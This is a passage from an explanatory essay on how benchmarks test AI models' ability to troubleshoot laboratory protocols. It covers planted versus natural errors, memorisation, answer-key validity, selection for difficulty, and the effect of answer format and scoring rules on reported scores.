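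For ProtocolQA2, Laurent and colleagues hired experts to introduce the errors, each of which had to cause an unambiguous bad result. The protocols are longer and more complex than those in ProtocolQA, and for some items the model has to find the error in a document such as a PDF. The prompt ends with a request for only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

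### When nothing is wrong with the protocol

Someone who takes ProtocolQA2 knows that the protocol contains an error, which a student with a failed plasmid preparation would not know. If every protocol in a test is flawed, readers cannot tell from the scores whether a model recognises errors or finds fault with everything. Telling the difference requires mixing in unaltered protocols as controls.

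Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, tested models on 2,649 short protocols, about half of them sound. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each flagged about 75% of the flawed protocols, but they also flagged 43% and 50% of the sound ones, respectively. Qwen3.8-flash-next flagged 51% of the flawed protocols and 10% of the sound ones. Med-PRM, a model for checking medical reasoning that the researchers adapted to the task, flagged 99.9% of the flawed protocols and 99.8% of the sound ones. If the test had not included sound protocols, Med-PRM would have looked like an almost perfect error detector.

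False alarms matter more when most protocols are sound. Suppose one in ten of a laboratory's protocols has a serious flaw. At GPT-6-luna's rates, a check of 100 protocols would flag about 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 38 of the 90 sound ones. A student who acted on every warning would change a working protocol about five times out of six.

Some of these false alarms may be real flaws. Language models helped label the errors, and the protocols that Shao and colleagues took from an existing dataset had no further human review. Still, their verifier caught 80% of the flawed protocols and flagged only 9% of the sound ones, so the two groups differ in ways a model can learn. However, the verifier was trained on more than 22,000 protocols built in the same way, and may partly have learned to recognize altered text.

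BioProBench also has controls, but the models tested on it tended to make the opposite mistake, and most missed many of the planted errors. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, which judged 58% to 65% of the error-correction items correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The two studies used different prompts and models, so it is hard to say why models gave too many warnings in one and too few in the other. In both, a model's score is affected by how readily it reports an error, which is separate from how much biology it knows.

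False alarms are less of a concern with ProtocolQA2 items because they describe a failure. A suitable control would pair a bad result with a sound protocol and a cause outside that protocol. In the plasmid example, step 2 would specify 5 minutes, the gel would look normal, and the restriction enzyme would have been left on the bench over the weekend. The right answer would be to keep the protocol unchanged and test the enzyme on DNA it is known to cut.

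### One error with one clean result

ProtocolQA2 requires an unambiguous bad result, which makes its items fairer to grade but excludes the partial failures that take up much of a scientist's time, such as a preparation that yields half the usual amount of plasmid. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in real research can be ambiguous and hard or impossible to verify.

Even a dramatic failure can have more than one explanation. If the plasmid question described only the enzyme's failure to cut, ethanol left on the column after step 5 would also explain the result. A model that proposed drying the column for longer would lose the mark, although a sensible scientist might try that first because it takes a minute. Including the fast-running band makes the answer key defensible, since leftover ethanol would not produce it. But a real student might not have run that gel, so the writer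 gives up some realism to get a single correct answer.

Shao and colleagues argue that a protocol is not wrong merely because it differs from a reference version, since most procedures have legitimate alternatives. *LabCompiler* grades repairs on their meaning, so a differently worded fix can earn full marks. But a repair must still be scientifically consistent with the reference, and an equally good fix of another kind might not be.

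Asking for one error stops a model from collecting marks by listing every possible problem, but it also rules out the short list that a good adviser often gives, with the cheapest check first. Real protocols can also have two errors that hide each other. If a plasmid protocol had both the 50-minute wait and no drying step, a student who corrected only the wait might still see the enzyme fail and wrongly conclude that the wait had been fine. A test with several errors per protocol would show whether models can handle this, but there is almost no evidence yet. In the test by Shao and colleagues, only 32 of the 1,304 flawed protocols contained more than one error.

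### Planted errors and natural ones

Ho and Berg object that nobody knows how well the artificial errors in ProtocolQA reflect the errors people really make. Someone inventing a mistake tends to pick one that is easy to describe and certain to ruin the experiment. People writing their own protocols make mistakes because they misremember a value, copy a step from a different method or forget that the reader has never done the procedure.

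*LabCompiler* directly compares planted errors with natural ones. Its 2,000 planted errors are divided equally among four types: replaced values or reagents, deleted steps, mismatches between steps, and instructions made too vague to follow, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer" in place of 500 microlitres. The natural errors come from 259 of the iGEM teams' protocols, which experts corrected. A model has to name the type of error and repair the protocol without any options to choose from. Two other models grade the repairs, and the scores run from 0 to 100.

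Natural errors were about as hard to repair as planted ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 39.5 on natural errors and 35.9 on planted ones, though it correctly identified the kind of error in only 44% of natural cases, compared with 51% of planted ones. Practice on planted errors also helped with natural ones. The LabCompiler system, which runs on the same model, stored lessons from 400 planted errors by comparing its repairs with the original protocols. With these lessons, its repair score rose from 46.9 to 54.0 on new planted errors and from 45.8 to 55.5 on natural ones.

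These results suggest that planted errors have much in common with the mistakes people make when writing protocols. But the experts kept a student protocol only if they could identify one main defect and a defensible correction, and they sorted the defects into the same four kinds as the planted ones. This filtering will have removed the messiest protocols, which probably differ most from what a benchmark writer would invent. The comparison also covers only errors in the written protocol, not failures like the forgotten tube in step 2, where the protocol was right but the student didn't follow it.

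The kind of damage affected repair scores far more than whether the error was natural. Claude Opus 5 scored 61.2 on replaced values and reagents, 56.2 on mismatched steps, 38.9 on deleted steps and 25.3 on vague instructions. Although a deleted step, unlike a replaced value, leaves nothing odd on the page, Claude Opus 5 correctly classified 78% of the deletions, so it could often tell that a step was missing without being able to restore it properly. The low score for vague instructions may be partly due to the answer key, since the rest of a protocol may give no clue that the original amount was 500 microlitres.

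The choice of alterations can therefore raise or lower a benchmark's scores regardless of the biology involved. A question set made up mostly of changed temperatures and times is likely to be easier than one made up of missing steps, even if both come from the same protocols.

### Memorised protocols

Models train on internet text that may include the protocols behind the questions. A model that has memorized the original protocol can find the planted error by comparing the two versions. ProtocolQA is particularly exposed to this problem, since OpenAI describes its free-text version as focusing on well-known published procedures.

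A question that can be answered from recall is not necessarily flawed. Knowing that plasmids should spend no more than five minutes in alkali is ordinary laboratory knowledge that applies to any protocol of this type, whereas remembering that the second step of one document gives "5 minutes" helps only with that document. Either kind of recall can produce the same correct answer, so the answer alone does not show which was used.

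Unpublished protocols are the simplest remedy, because a model cannot have read them. ProtocolQA2 includes some that experts submitted, but Laurent and colleagues report results only for the set as a whole. Separate scores for published and unpublished protocols would be more informative. If models did much better on the published ones, and the two groups were otherwise equally difficult, memory would be the likely reason.

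When Liu and colleagues altered the numerical values in the passages for BioProBench's question-answering task, performance stayed stable, and they concluded that models were relying on the passage rather than on memory. This is reassuring for question answering, where the model usually has to look up a value in the passage, but it is weaker evidence about error-spotting, where remembering the original value directly reveals the answer.

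Paraphrasing would make it harder to match a protocol to a remembered text. *LabCompiler* includes a suitable method, in which experts designed ten rewrites for each of 50 protocols, reordering the content, replacing words or converting units while keeping the meaning. The researchers used the rewrites to check whether their system converts equivalent protocols into the same machine-readable steps, which it mostly did, but not to test error-spotting. If a model found the 50-minute wait in the published wording but missed it in a paraphrase, it would probably have been relying on the wording.

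Graders can also ask for the reason behind an answer. Liu and colleagues had models explain their verdicts on possible errors, and a second model compared each explanation with the recorded reason. The second model agreed with human experts on 94% of a sample of 200. The tested models often gave the right verdict for an invalid reason. This is the most direct evidence that models can answer this kind of question correctly without causal understanding, although a right-or-wrong verdict is much easier to guess than a specific fix.

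### Looking up the correct protocol

Ho and Berg's second objection to ProtocolQA is that people planning to misuse biology can get the correct public protocol themselves. They would have no reason to work from a copy with errors, so it is unclear what the test measures. Similarly, a student with the faulty plasmid protocol could quickly find a standard version online and see that the wait should be 5 minutes.

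Looking things up seems to make these questions much easier. Liu and colleagues built an agent that searches their collection of protocols before it answers. On BioProBench's error-correction task, the agent's F1 score was 82%, against 59% for the model without search. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right. The questions came from the same collection, so some of the gain may come from finding the unaltered text. On 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, searching the collection raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%, a difference of about four questions.

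The objection is right about what a user would do. The best reply is that the items sample an ability and were never meant to rehearse a real task. An eye chart is a fair test of eyesight even though patients do not need to read rows of shrinking letters in daily life. Similarly, a model that can explain why 50 minutes in alkali ruins a plasmid may be able to explain other failures, including those that no published protocol covers.

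How much a correct answer shows about troubleshooting skill depends on how the model found it. If models mostly solve these items by recalling the published protocol or noticing odd numbers, their scores are little guide to what they would do with an unfamiliar failure. Writing items that neither a search nor a good memory can solve would address both the objection that answers can be looked up and the worry that models have memorised the protocols.

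An error-spotting question can test whether a model understands a protocol by changing the experiment so that a published value becomes wrong. Suppose a student needs ten times as much plasmid, so she starts with 50 ml of bacteria instead of 5 ml and follows the rest of the protocol exactly. The cells burst poorly and her yield is low. Her buffer volumes all match the original, so a comparison with the published text would suggest that they are correct. A model can recognise that 250 microlitres of buffer is too little for ten times as many cells only if it knows what the buffers do. BenchBench-Protocol includes tasks about adapting protocols, so it comes closer to testing this knowledge than the four benchmarks built on planted errors.

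## Troubleshooting questions drawn from laboratory experience

Benchmark writers can get questions that no published protocol answers by asking scientists what has gone wrong in their own laboratories. The Western blot, a routine test for whether a sample contains a particular protein, often goes wrong. A scientist separates the sample's proteins, moves them onto a thin membrane and soaks the membrane in milk, whose proteins cover the bare patches. She then adds antibodies that stick to the target protein and produce light, and washes off any that haven't stuck. If all goes well, she sees a single glowing band.

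Suppose a researcher's whole membrane glows one week. After several attempts, she gets a clean band by replacing the milk with albumin, a protein from cow's blood, and concludes that her antibody had been sticking to something in the milk. When a benchmark writer later asks her for a difficult problem, she describes the glowing membrane and gives albumin as the answer.

Items like this should have better content validity than planted errors, because a person who plants errors can use only the mistakes she thinks of and always puts the fault in the protocol. Here the protocol worked for most antibodies, and the trouble came from a combination its author had not foreseen. Questions from many laboratories should include more failures of this sort. They may still misrepresent how often each failure happens, because hardly anyone logs every failed blot, and an expert asked for examples will probably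 recall a problem that took her a month to solve before she recalls forgetting to add the antibody.

### Question sets written from experts' knowledge

Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote and peer-reviewed the VCT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the 322 questions that OpenAI now uses. Each question presents a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true statements and no others. A question about the blot could include a photograph of the membrane, in which the model would have to recognise the even glow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, reports 350 questions, so scores in the two documents may not come from the same set.

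According to Ho and Berg, the VCT's questions were meant to be practically relevant and impossible to answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench, partly because it targets tacit knowledge, while LAB-Bench builds on published information.

Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience in national-security work on dangerous biological agents, helped OpenAI write 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some cover tacit knowledge that an outsider could get only by tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers or by knowing people in the field. Others cover troubleshooting, and only people who have tried the protocol should know the answers. In Collins's terms, much of this is relational tacit knowledge, since somebody could explain it if you knew whom to ask. OpenAI has not published the questions,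 which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the answers.

OpenAI's o1 system card describes a related set of 50 free-text questions, for which virologists and molecular biologists recounted specific troubleshooting steps from their careers.

After the AI evaluator METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss, OpenAI made changes that included creating TroubleshootingBench, a protocol test that models could not have seen in training. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had used. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each introducing a subtle or realistic error in execution and describing the resulting failure. After independent expert review, the set had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

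The protocols in TroubleshootingBench come from experience, but experts may have predicted the failures without observing them. OpenAI's account mentions no laboratory runs of the faulty procedures. An expert can safely predict that skipping the washes will make a membrane glow. It is much harder to predict whether the whole membrane would glow, only patches would, or nothing unusual would happen if the student in the question merely rocked it too gently during the washes. Experts who adapted a protocol from a publication also had to change several of its steps significantly. These changes make the published version less useful to a model that remembers it, but if an expert made them only for the benchmark, nobody may have run even the supposedly correct version.

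### Tasks recovered from scientists' own records

These sets depend on what experts remember or can imagine. Sivakumar and colleagues at Benchling instead built BenchBench-Protocol from records of scientists' changes to published protocols. Scientists who keep their work on Benchling's platform often edit published protocols there, and the team compared the edited versions with the originals to create 149 tasks from 96 protocols. They argue that tasks experts write on request, even plausible ones, may not match the mix of changes that scientists make in real work.

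In the blot example, the published protocol might specify blocking with milk and incubating with the antibody for one hour at room temperature. The scientist's version uses albumin, a more dilute antibody and an overnight incubation in the cold room. The task would include the published protocol and a question in her voice, such as "My whole membrane glows and I think it's the milk. What should I change?" A rubric based on her edits would give credit for suggesting albumin. It might also give credit for warning her that diluting the antibody in milk, which many protocols recommend, would bring the problem back. The benchmark's rubrics are meant to capture consequences like this for later steps.

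Troubleshooting is the main purpose of 29 of the tasks. Another 38 involve checking a plan for gaps or mistakes, 35 involve interpreting a measurement, and 23 involve deciding what to write down, such as the batch number of a reagent. Only 14 are mainly about specifying a new or changed procedure. The tasks are a reasonable sample of the thinking that goes on around a protocol, but the total score measures more than troubleshooting.

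At least two reviewers checked each task. All reviewers had a PhD in a relevant field and had worked as a scientist for at least three years. They rated the question's relevance and scientific soundness, the rubric's accuracy and depth of reasoning, and the task's overall quality. Sivakumar and colleagues kept a task only if it received one of the top two grades on every measure except depth of reasoning.

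Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available rubric credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse when a task depended on an expert's sense of the "most likely" or "best" approach. Based on an informal reading of the failures, Sivakumar and colleagues think this may explain weaker results in troubleshooting and adaptation. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's announcement of the benchmark, Singhal describes models that took measurements at face value without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible signs that it was not, and missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

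Models may do badly on these tasks because they lack practical judgement, or because the rubric for the "best" approach records one scientist's preference, which other competent scientists would not share. Giving the tasks to ten scientists who had not seen the rubrics would help separate these explanations. If most of them chose the rubric's approach and the models did not, the models would probably lack practical judgement. If the scientists disagreed with each other, the rubric would be the likelier problem.

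Sivakumar and colleagues did not collect human scores. They rely instead on the reviewers' judgement that the tasks are answerable, which is a weaker standard because a reviewer can find a rubric sensible and still have answered differently. Without a human baseline, nobody knows whether 59.2% is better or worse than a typical scientist would score. Even the best of ten attempts by Claude Opus 5 on each task would miss about a quarter of the credit. Some of that credit may be for knowledge the model lacks, and some for details of one laboratory's situation that nobody could have guessed.

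No one tried the models' suggestions at the bench. Singhal describes the scientists' own changes as having got protocols to work, but the paper by Sivakumar and colleagues does not describe checking whether the changed experiment succeeded. It describes comparing the two versions and having experts review the result.

Each model also had to answer without asking clarifying questions. A colleague would probably ask which antibody the scientist was using before blaming the milk. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that models might do better if they could ask such questions. The repair system in *LabCompiler* is more cautious and leaves ambiguities for a person to clarify when it cannot resolve them from the evidence.

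### What expert ratings can establish

*LifeSciBench*, a broader benchmark by OpenAI and a company called Tacit Labs, is the largest attempt to show that such tasks are realistic. Liu, Ho and colleagues collected its 750 tasks from 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, one of which combines troubleshooting with quality control, planning and checking whether a project is feasible.

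Liu, Ho and colleagues first surveyed practising scientists about the kinds of work they did most often. Starting from the job itself is a good way to build content validity. But the number of tasks in each category does not seem to match how scientists spend their time. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) mentions only nine tasks on scientific communication, although many scientists spend a large part of the week writing and presenting.

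After the tasks were complete, 453 reviewers who had not written any of them rated their quality. Almost all had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years in their fields. When asked "Does this task reflect realistic real-world life science work?", they agreed in 98.3% of cases. The paper reports that 86.8% agreed strongly, while the announcement gives 90.4%. Agreement was above 96% on the other three questions, which covered the reasoning tested, the scientific basis of the task and its overall usefulness.

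These ratings are evidence of face validity, because the reviewers judged the tasks by looking at them. They also support one part of content validity, because people who do the work recognised each task as belonging to it. They do not show that the tasks cover the work in the right proportions, since 750 realistic questions about Western blots alone could have earned the same ratings.

The ratings also don't measure whether high scores go with success in the laboratory. A cardiologist can confirm that an exam question describes a realistic patient without knowing whether doctors who answer it correctly lose fewer patients. OpenAI accepts this limit and describes strong performance as evidence of ability on realistic tasks, not as a direct measure of research impact. Liu, Ho and colleagues suggest comparing scores with the results of studies in working laboratories, which would provide the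 missing criterion evidence.

Near-unanimous ratings are also hard to interpret without knowing what reviewers would have rejected. The researchers could have tested this by mixing in items from older benchmarks without telling the reviewers. Agreement of 98.3% would mean little if ProtocolQA's planted errors had also received 95%, but it would be good evidence that the newer tasks are more realistic if those errors had received 60%.

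BenchBench-Protocol's ratings are even weaker evidence, because its makers used them to choose the tasks and kept only those with high ratings. The LifeSciBench reviewers rated a finished set of tasks, so their ratings could have been low.

### Whether the answer key is right

A realistic question can still be paired with a wrong answer. The scientist with the glowing membrane remembers that albumin fixed it, but she had also diluted her antibody further, and too much antibody is another common cause of a glowing background. She may have opened a fresh bottle of washing solution that day as well. Her record includes only what she chose to write down, and it doesn't identify which change mattered. She may have used the cold room overnight only for convenience, not to reduce the glow.

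She could find out by cutting one membrane into four strips. One would get the original treatment, one albumin, one the more dilute antibody, and one both changes. If the albumin strip still glowed and the dilute-antibody strip was clean, the remedy she remembered would be wrong. If both were clean, it would be right but too narrow, because either change would have been enough.

As with planted errors, an answer key that is too narrow penalises good advice, here the suggestion to dilute the antibody. A wrong key rewards models for repeating the same mistaken belief. Models learn from what scientists write, so if many scientists wrongly credit albumin with fixing problems, a model may well give the answer in the key.

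Lists of true and false statements, as in the VCT, avoid part of this problem because more than one remedy can be marked correct. But the writer must also be sure which statements are false. To mark "washing for twice as long would clear the background" as false, she has to know that longer washing would fail. Scientists seldom find that out, because they stop trying remedies once one works. Because the VCT uses all-or-nothing scoring, one doubtful statement can make the whole item unreliable.

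Experts' scores on the Gryphon questions suggest that, as a group, they agree with most of the answer key, though individual experts often choose other answers. The most common answer among experts matches the key on 80% of the 60 questions, so it counts as wrong on about 12. The median score for individual experts was 57% in OpenAI's o1 report, where guessing would give 25%.

The 12 or so disputed questions are hard to interpret because the set is meant to test knowledge that people gain only by trying a protocol. Most experts who have not tried the protocol should miss such a question, but their answers would also disagree with the key if the key were wrong. As question writers get better at finding obscure knowledge, a vote among other experts becomes a less useful check.

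The same ambiguity affects the other sets. The 36 virologists who took the VCT averaged 22.1%, and Ho and Berg point out that they had internet access and were answering questions from their own specialities. Ho and Berg think the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus. They also argue that the extensive review makes it implausible that half of the questions are faulty. That seems right, but a much smaller share of faulty questions would still matter when comparing two models with close scores.

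The 80th-percentile score among the 12 experts who took TroubleshootingBench was 36.4%, compared with 54% for experts at the same percentile on OpenAI's free-text version of ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench's questions, which are drawn from personal protocols, were evidently harder for experts, perhaps because they test knowledge that differs between laboratories. Answer keys that accept only one of several workable answers would also lower the scores.

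Recent model results raise similar doubts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, slightly below the previous model, and suggested that the test might be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher. If scores have stopped rising at about 50%, some of the remaining questions may be impossible to answer from the information given. But refusals may also explain part of the plateau, since GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI is considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and the Gryphon questions.

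### What independent review can and cannot remove

Benchmark makers reply that reviewers remove idiosyncratic items. Singhal describes learning to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning, and BenchBench-Protocol reviewers could reject a task if its rubric was scientifically inaccurate. An experienced reviewer would probably see that the night in the cold room was a matter of convenience and remove it from the rubric. LifeSciBench had a stricter rule, requiring each task to have either an answer that reviewers could verify or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. These checks should catch many plainly wrong answer keys.

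Reviewers are much less likely to catch a wrong answer that has a plausible explanation. Some antibodies do stick to proteins in milk, so two reviewers could reasonably accept that this one did. Neither can examine the old bottle of washing solution. They can judge whether the scientist's explanation is plausible, but only an experiment could show whether it is true. Adding more reviewers does not help if they all learned that explanation from the same textbooks.

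Reviewers who see the proposed answer may also accept it too easily. Having them answer the question before they see the key would be a stricter test. If several independently suggested diluting the antibody, the question writer would know to accept that remedy too.

Strict agreement rules also exclude useful questions. Suppose one laboratory discovers that a certain brand of membrane glows unless it dries completely before use. The trick works, but few other scientists know it, so a question about it would probably fail a 90% agreement rule. A benchmark limited to answers that nearly everyone accepts will leave out much of the knowledge that makes experienced scientists useful to consult. It will also leave out problems on which good scientists disagree, even though Liu, Ho and colleagues set out to test judgement under that kind of ambiguity.

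Experiments could settle some of these cases. The four strips would take a day or two and use little material. Benchmark makers could choose 20 harmless items at random and, for each, try both the official remedy and the most popular rejected one. Even this small sample would give a rough estimate of how often the answer keys are wrong or too narrow. The accounts of TroubleshootingBench, BenchBench-Protocol and LifeSciBench report no such tests.

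### How selecting for difficulty skews the sample

Benchmark makers want hard questions because easy ones soon stop distinguishing between models. But a question can look hard because its answer key is wrong. Suppose a writer has 1,000 draft questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model that answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. The model will miss 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. If the writer keeps only the questions the model missed, about one in five will be faulty, up from one in 20.

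GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has a safeguard against wrong answer keys. Its hardest subset contains only the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). A question with a wrong key would seldom qualify, because both experts would have to make the same mistake. Protocol benchmarks could use a similar rule, though it would again exclude tricks that only a few people know. The 171 LifeSciBench tasks that none of the five tested models ever passed would be a sensible place to start looking for faulty keys.

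Selecting for difficulty also changes which problems appear, even when every answer key is correct. Beginners' blots probably fail mostly for ordinary reasons, such as too much antibody or hurried washing, and a short search would turn up the remedy. A writer who wants questions that nobody can look up has to leave these problems out. The benchmark then no longer reflects what usually goes wrong, even though its questions come from real experience.

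This matters less for experts, who have usually ruled out the ordinary causes before asking for help. Novices mostly need help with the failures that the benchmark omits. A model that scores 30% on hard troubleshooting items could still help a beginner fix most failed blots. Another model could suggest the obscure trick with the membrane but fail to ask whether the beginner had added the antibody.

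A teaching laboratory could help correct this by recording every failed experiment for a term, along with whatever eventually fixed it. Questions chosen at random from that log would reflect how often each problem occurs. Benchmark makers could then report scores on these questions separately from scores on the hard cases.

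## How answer format and scoring change what is measured

A benchmark writer who has a failed experiment and an explanation for it still has to choose an answer format. This choice can change scores by tens of points, and it changes which abilities the scores reflect.

Suppose a student measures the protein in her cell extracts with the Bradford test, in which a brown dye turns blue when it binds protein. She compares the extracts with standards, which are solutions with known amounts of protein. The standards look normal, but every extract appears rich in protein, even one from a tube that held hardly any cells. The cause is Triton X-100, the detergent she used to break the cells open, which also turns the dye blue. She made the standards in water, so they contained no detergent.

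### One problem in four formats

In a single-choice version, the model picks the cause from five options: detergent in the extracts, expired dye, a faulty lamp in the instrument, too many cells, or protein that has broken down. It only has to recognise the right answer, and it can narrow the list to two without knowing how detergent affects the dye. Expired dye or a faulty lamp would have spoiled the standards too, and too many cells cannot explain the nearly empty tube.

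A multiple-response version might list five statements, and the model must judge every one:

1. Detergent could be turning the dye blue.
2. Adding dye to the detergent solution alone, with no cells, would test this explanation.
3. The normal standards show that the readings for the extracts are correct.
4. Leaving the extracts in the dye for longer would correct the readings.
5. Making the standards in the same detergent solution would solve the problem.

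Statements 1 and 2 are true, and 3 and 4 are false. Statement 5 is doubtful. The remedy works if the solution contains only a little detergent, but a lot of detergent turns the dye so blue that protein barely changes the colour.

For a short free answer, the question might be "Why do all the extracts read so high?" The model then has to produce the cause itself and can't find it by eliminating options. But detergent is well known to interfere with this test, so a model could name it without using the clue about the nearly empty tube.

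A rubric-graded question might be "What should I do next?" A good plan would be to test the detergent alone, switch to a protein test that tolerates detergent, and measure the nearly empty tube again. This kind of answer is closest to what the student needs, but it is also the hardest to grade because good plans can differ.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share c of single-choice questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected score is s = c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

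c = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a 2024 blog post about the company's tests for chemical, biological and other weapons risks, gives scores on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA. GPT-4o scored 57%, the later o1-preview 81%, and human experts with internet access about 79%. Blind guessing would score 20%. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 46%, 76% and about 74%, and widens the gap between the two models from 24 points to 30.

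The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. If a model knew nothing about detergent but could always narrow five options to two, it would score 50% on average by guessing between them, and its corrected score would imply that it knew 37.5% of the answers.

### The all-or-nothing rule in the VCT

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for 13 models, writes the test's all-or-nothing rule as:

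Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracketed term is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a model that judges four of five statements correctly scores 0 on that question.

A blind guess marks all n true-or-false statements in an item correctly about once in 2ⁿ attempts, or once in 32 for five statements. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, she gets the whole item right with probability pⁿ, so a score of s implies an accuracy per statement of s^(1/n).

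Expert virologists scored 22.1% on the VCT. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks VCT results, lists OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 44%, rounded from 43.8%. If every item had five statements, these scores would correspond to about 74% and 85% per statement. On that assumption, o3 needed an advantage of only about 11 points per statement to get twice as many items right as the experts.

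Real items have between four and ten statements, and the estimates change with the number:

| Statements per item | Blind guessing | Experts, per statement | o3, per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 74% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 86% | 92% |

Independence is also an assumption, and probably a poor one, because someone who knows that detergent affects the dye will tend to get several statements right together. Suppose each item has five statements. At one extreme, experts either know everything about an item or guess at all of it, and their 22.1% score would mean that they knew about 20% of the items and judged only 60% of statements correctly. If every failed item instead contained exactly one mistake, they would have judged 84% of statements correctly. The same two cases give 71% and 89% for o3. These ranges overlap, so the total scores alone do not prove that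 o3 judged individual statements better than the experts, although it probably did. Publishing the results for each statement would settle the question.

Under this rule, a person who judges each of five clear statements correctly 95% of the time gets the whole item right 77% of the time. If she has to guess on one of them, as she might on statement 5, that falls to 41%. This may partly explain why experts score so low even on everyday material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI helps beginners, reports that experts averaged 32.5% on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory work and uses the same scoring rule. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up.

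### Partial credit

A more forgiving rule would give one point for each correct judgement, so blind guessing would earn 50%. With five independent statements per item, the experts would score 74% and o3 85%. o3 would then have a modest lead instead of double the experts' score, even though the answers were the same.

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of scoring when they gave VCT questions to novices. The novices got 5.1% of the questions entirely right with only the internet and 27.7% with AI models. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to a rise in accuracy per statement from 55%, slightly better than a coin toss, to 77%. The researchers also measured edit distance, the number of statements someone would have to add or remove to correct an answer. Novices with AI models had shorter edit distances at every checkpoint, so their advantage did not depend on the all-or-nothing rule.

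The rule could also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump on a chart of VCT scores. A model whose accuracy per statement rises from 85% to 95% goes from getting 44% of five-statement items right to getting 77% right.

All-or-nothing scoring suits advice where one error ruins the experiment, and partial credit suits a user who can easily try several suggestions. Neither rule weights errors by how serious they are. A student who skips the detergent-only check loses some evidence, while one who believes statement 3 will carry false protein readings into her next experiment, yet both errors receive the same penalty under either rule.

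### From multiple choice to free text

OpenAI calls its free-text version of ProtocolQA harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice original. The expert reference score for the free-text version is 54% and comes from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory work, whereas the experts who took the multiple-choice test scored about 79%. Every model in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 scored below 54% on the free-text version, but o1-preview, a much older model, had already matched the experts on the multiple-choice version in 2024. Whether models appear to have caught up with experts at this task therefore depends on the answer format.

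Guessing explains only a small part of the experts' drop from 79% on the multiple-choice test to 54% on the open-ended one. Correcting for it lowers the multiple-choice score to 74%, which still leaves a gap of 20 points. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between recognising a remedy and thinking of one, but different scientists took the two tests, which may also contribute. OpenAI describes the errors in these protocols as "egregious", so 54% is surprisingly low for people who work with such protocols. Some of them may have lost marks for workable fixes that the answer key did not include.

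The drop in scores from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 is larger but harder to interpret. Laurent and colleagues found that models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 in the task families the two benchmarks share. They attribute the gap to open-ended answers and more realistic contexts, such as having to find information in a file. The questions also changed, so answer format alone cannot explain the drop.

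Changing the context a model receives can lower its scores even when the answer format stays the same. Laurent and colleagues wrote three versions of LABBench2's questions about figures and tables, all requiring free-text answers. The model receives an image of the figure, the whole paper, or nothing, in which case it has to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell from each version to the next. A similar experiment with protocols could present the Bradford problem with the relevant steps quoted, with the full protocol attached, and with no protocol. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would keep the text fixed and give the same models the same questions with and without answer options.

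### How a model grades a plan

Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so benchmark makers usually have another model do it. In BenchBench-Protocol, the grader receives one rubric criterion at a time and gives the answer 0 for no credit, 1 for partial credit or 2 for full credit. Each criterion has a weight, and the final score is the weighted sum of the grades divided by the highest possible sum:

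Score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ 2wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and gⱼ is its grade. A rubric for the Bradford problem might give a weight of 4 for identifying the detergent, 2 for testing it alone, and 4 for proposing a way to measure protein despite it. An answer that blames the detergent, omits the test, and adds only "try a different method" might earn grades of 2, 0 and 1. The weighted sum is 12 out of a possible 20, or 60%, although the student still doesn't know which method to use.

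GPT-5.6 Terra graded every answer in the main results, including its own. As a check, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade the answers to 20 of the 149 tasks. The two graders gave the same grade 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. But Claude Opus 5 gave higher scores to all nine models, by 5.7 points on average, and none of the nine confidence intervals includes zero. Sivakumar and colleagues report these differences in the appendix, but write in the main text that there were no significant scoring differences between the graders.

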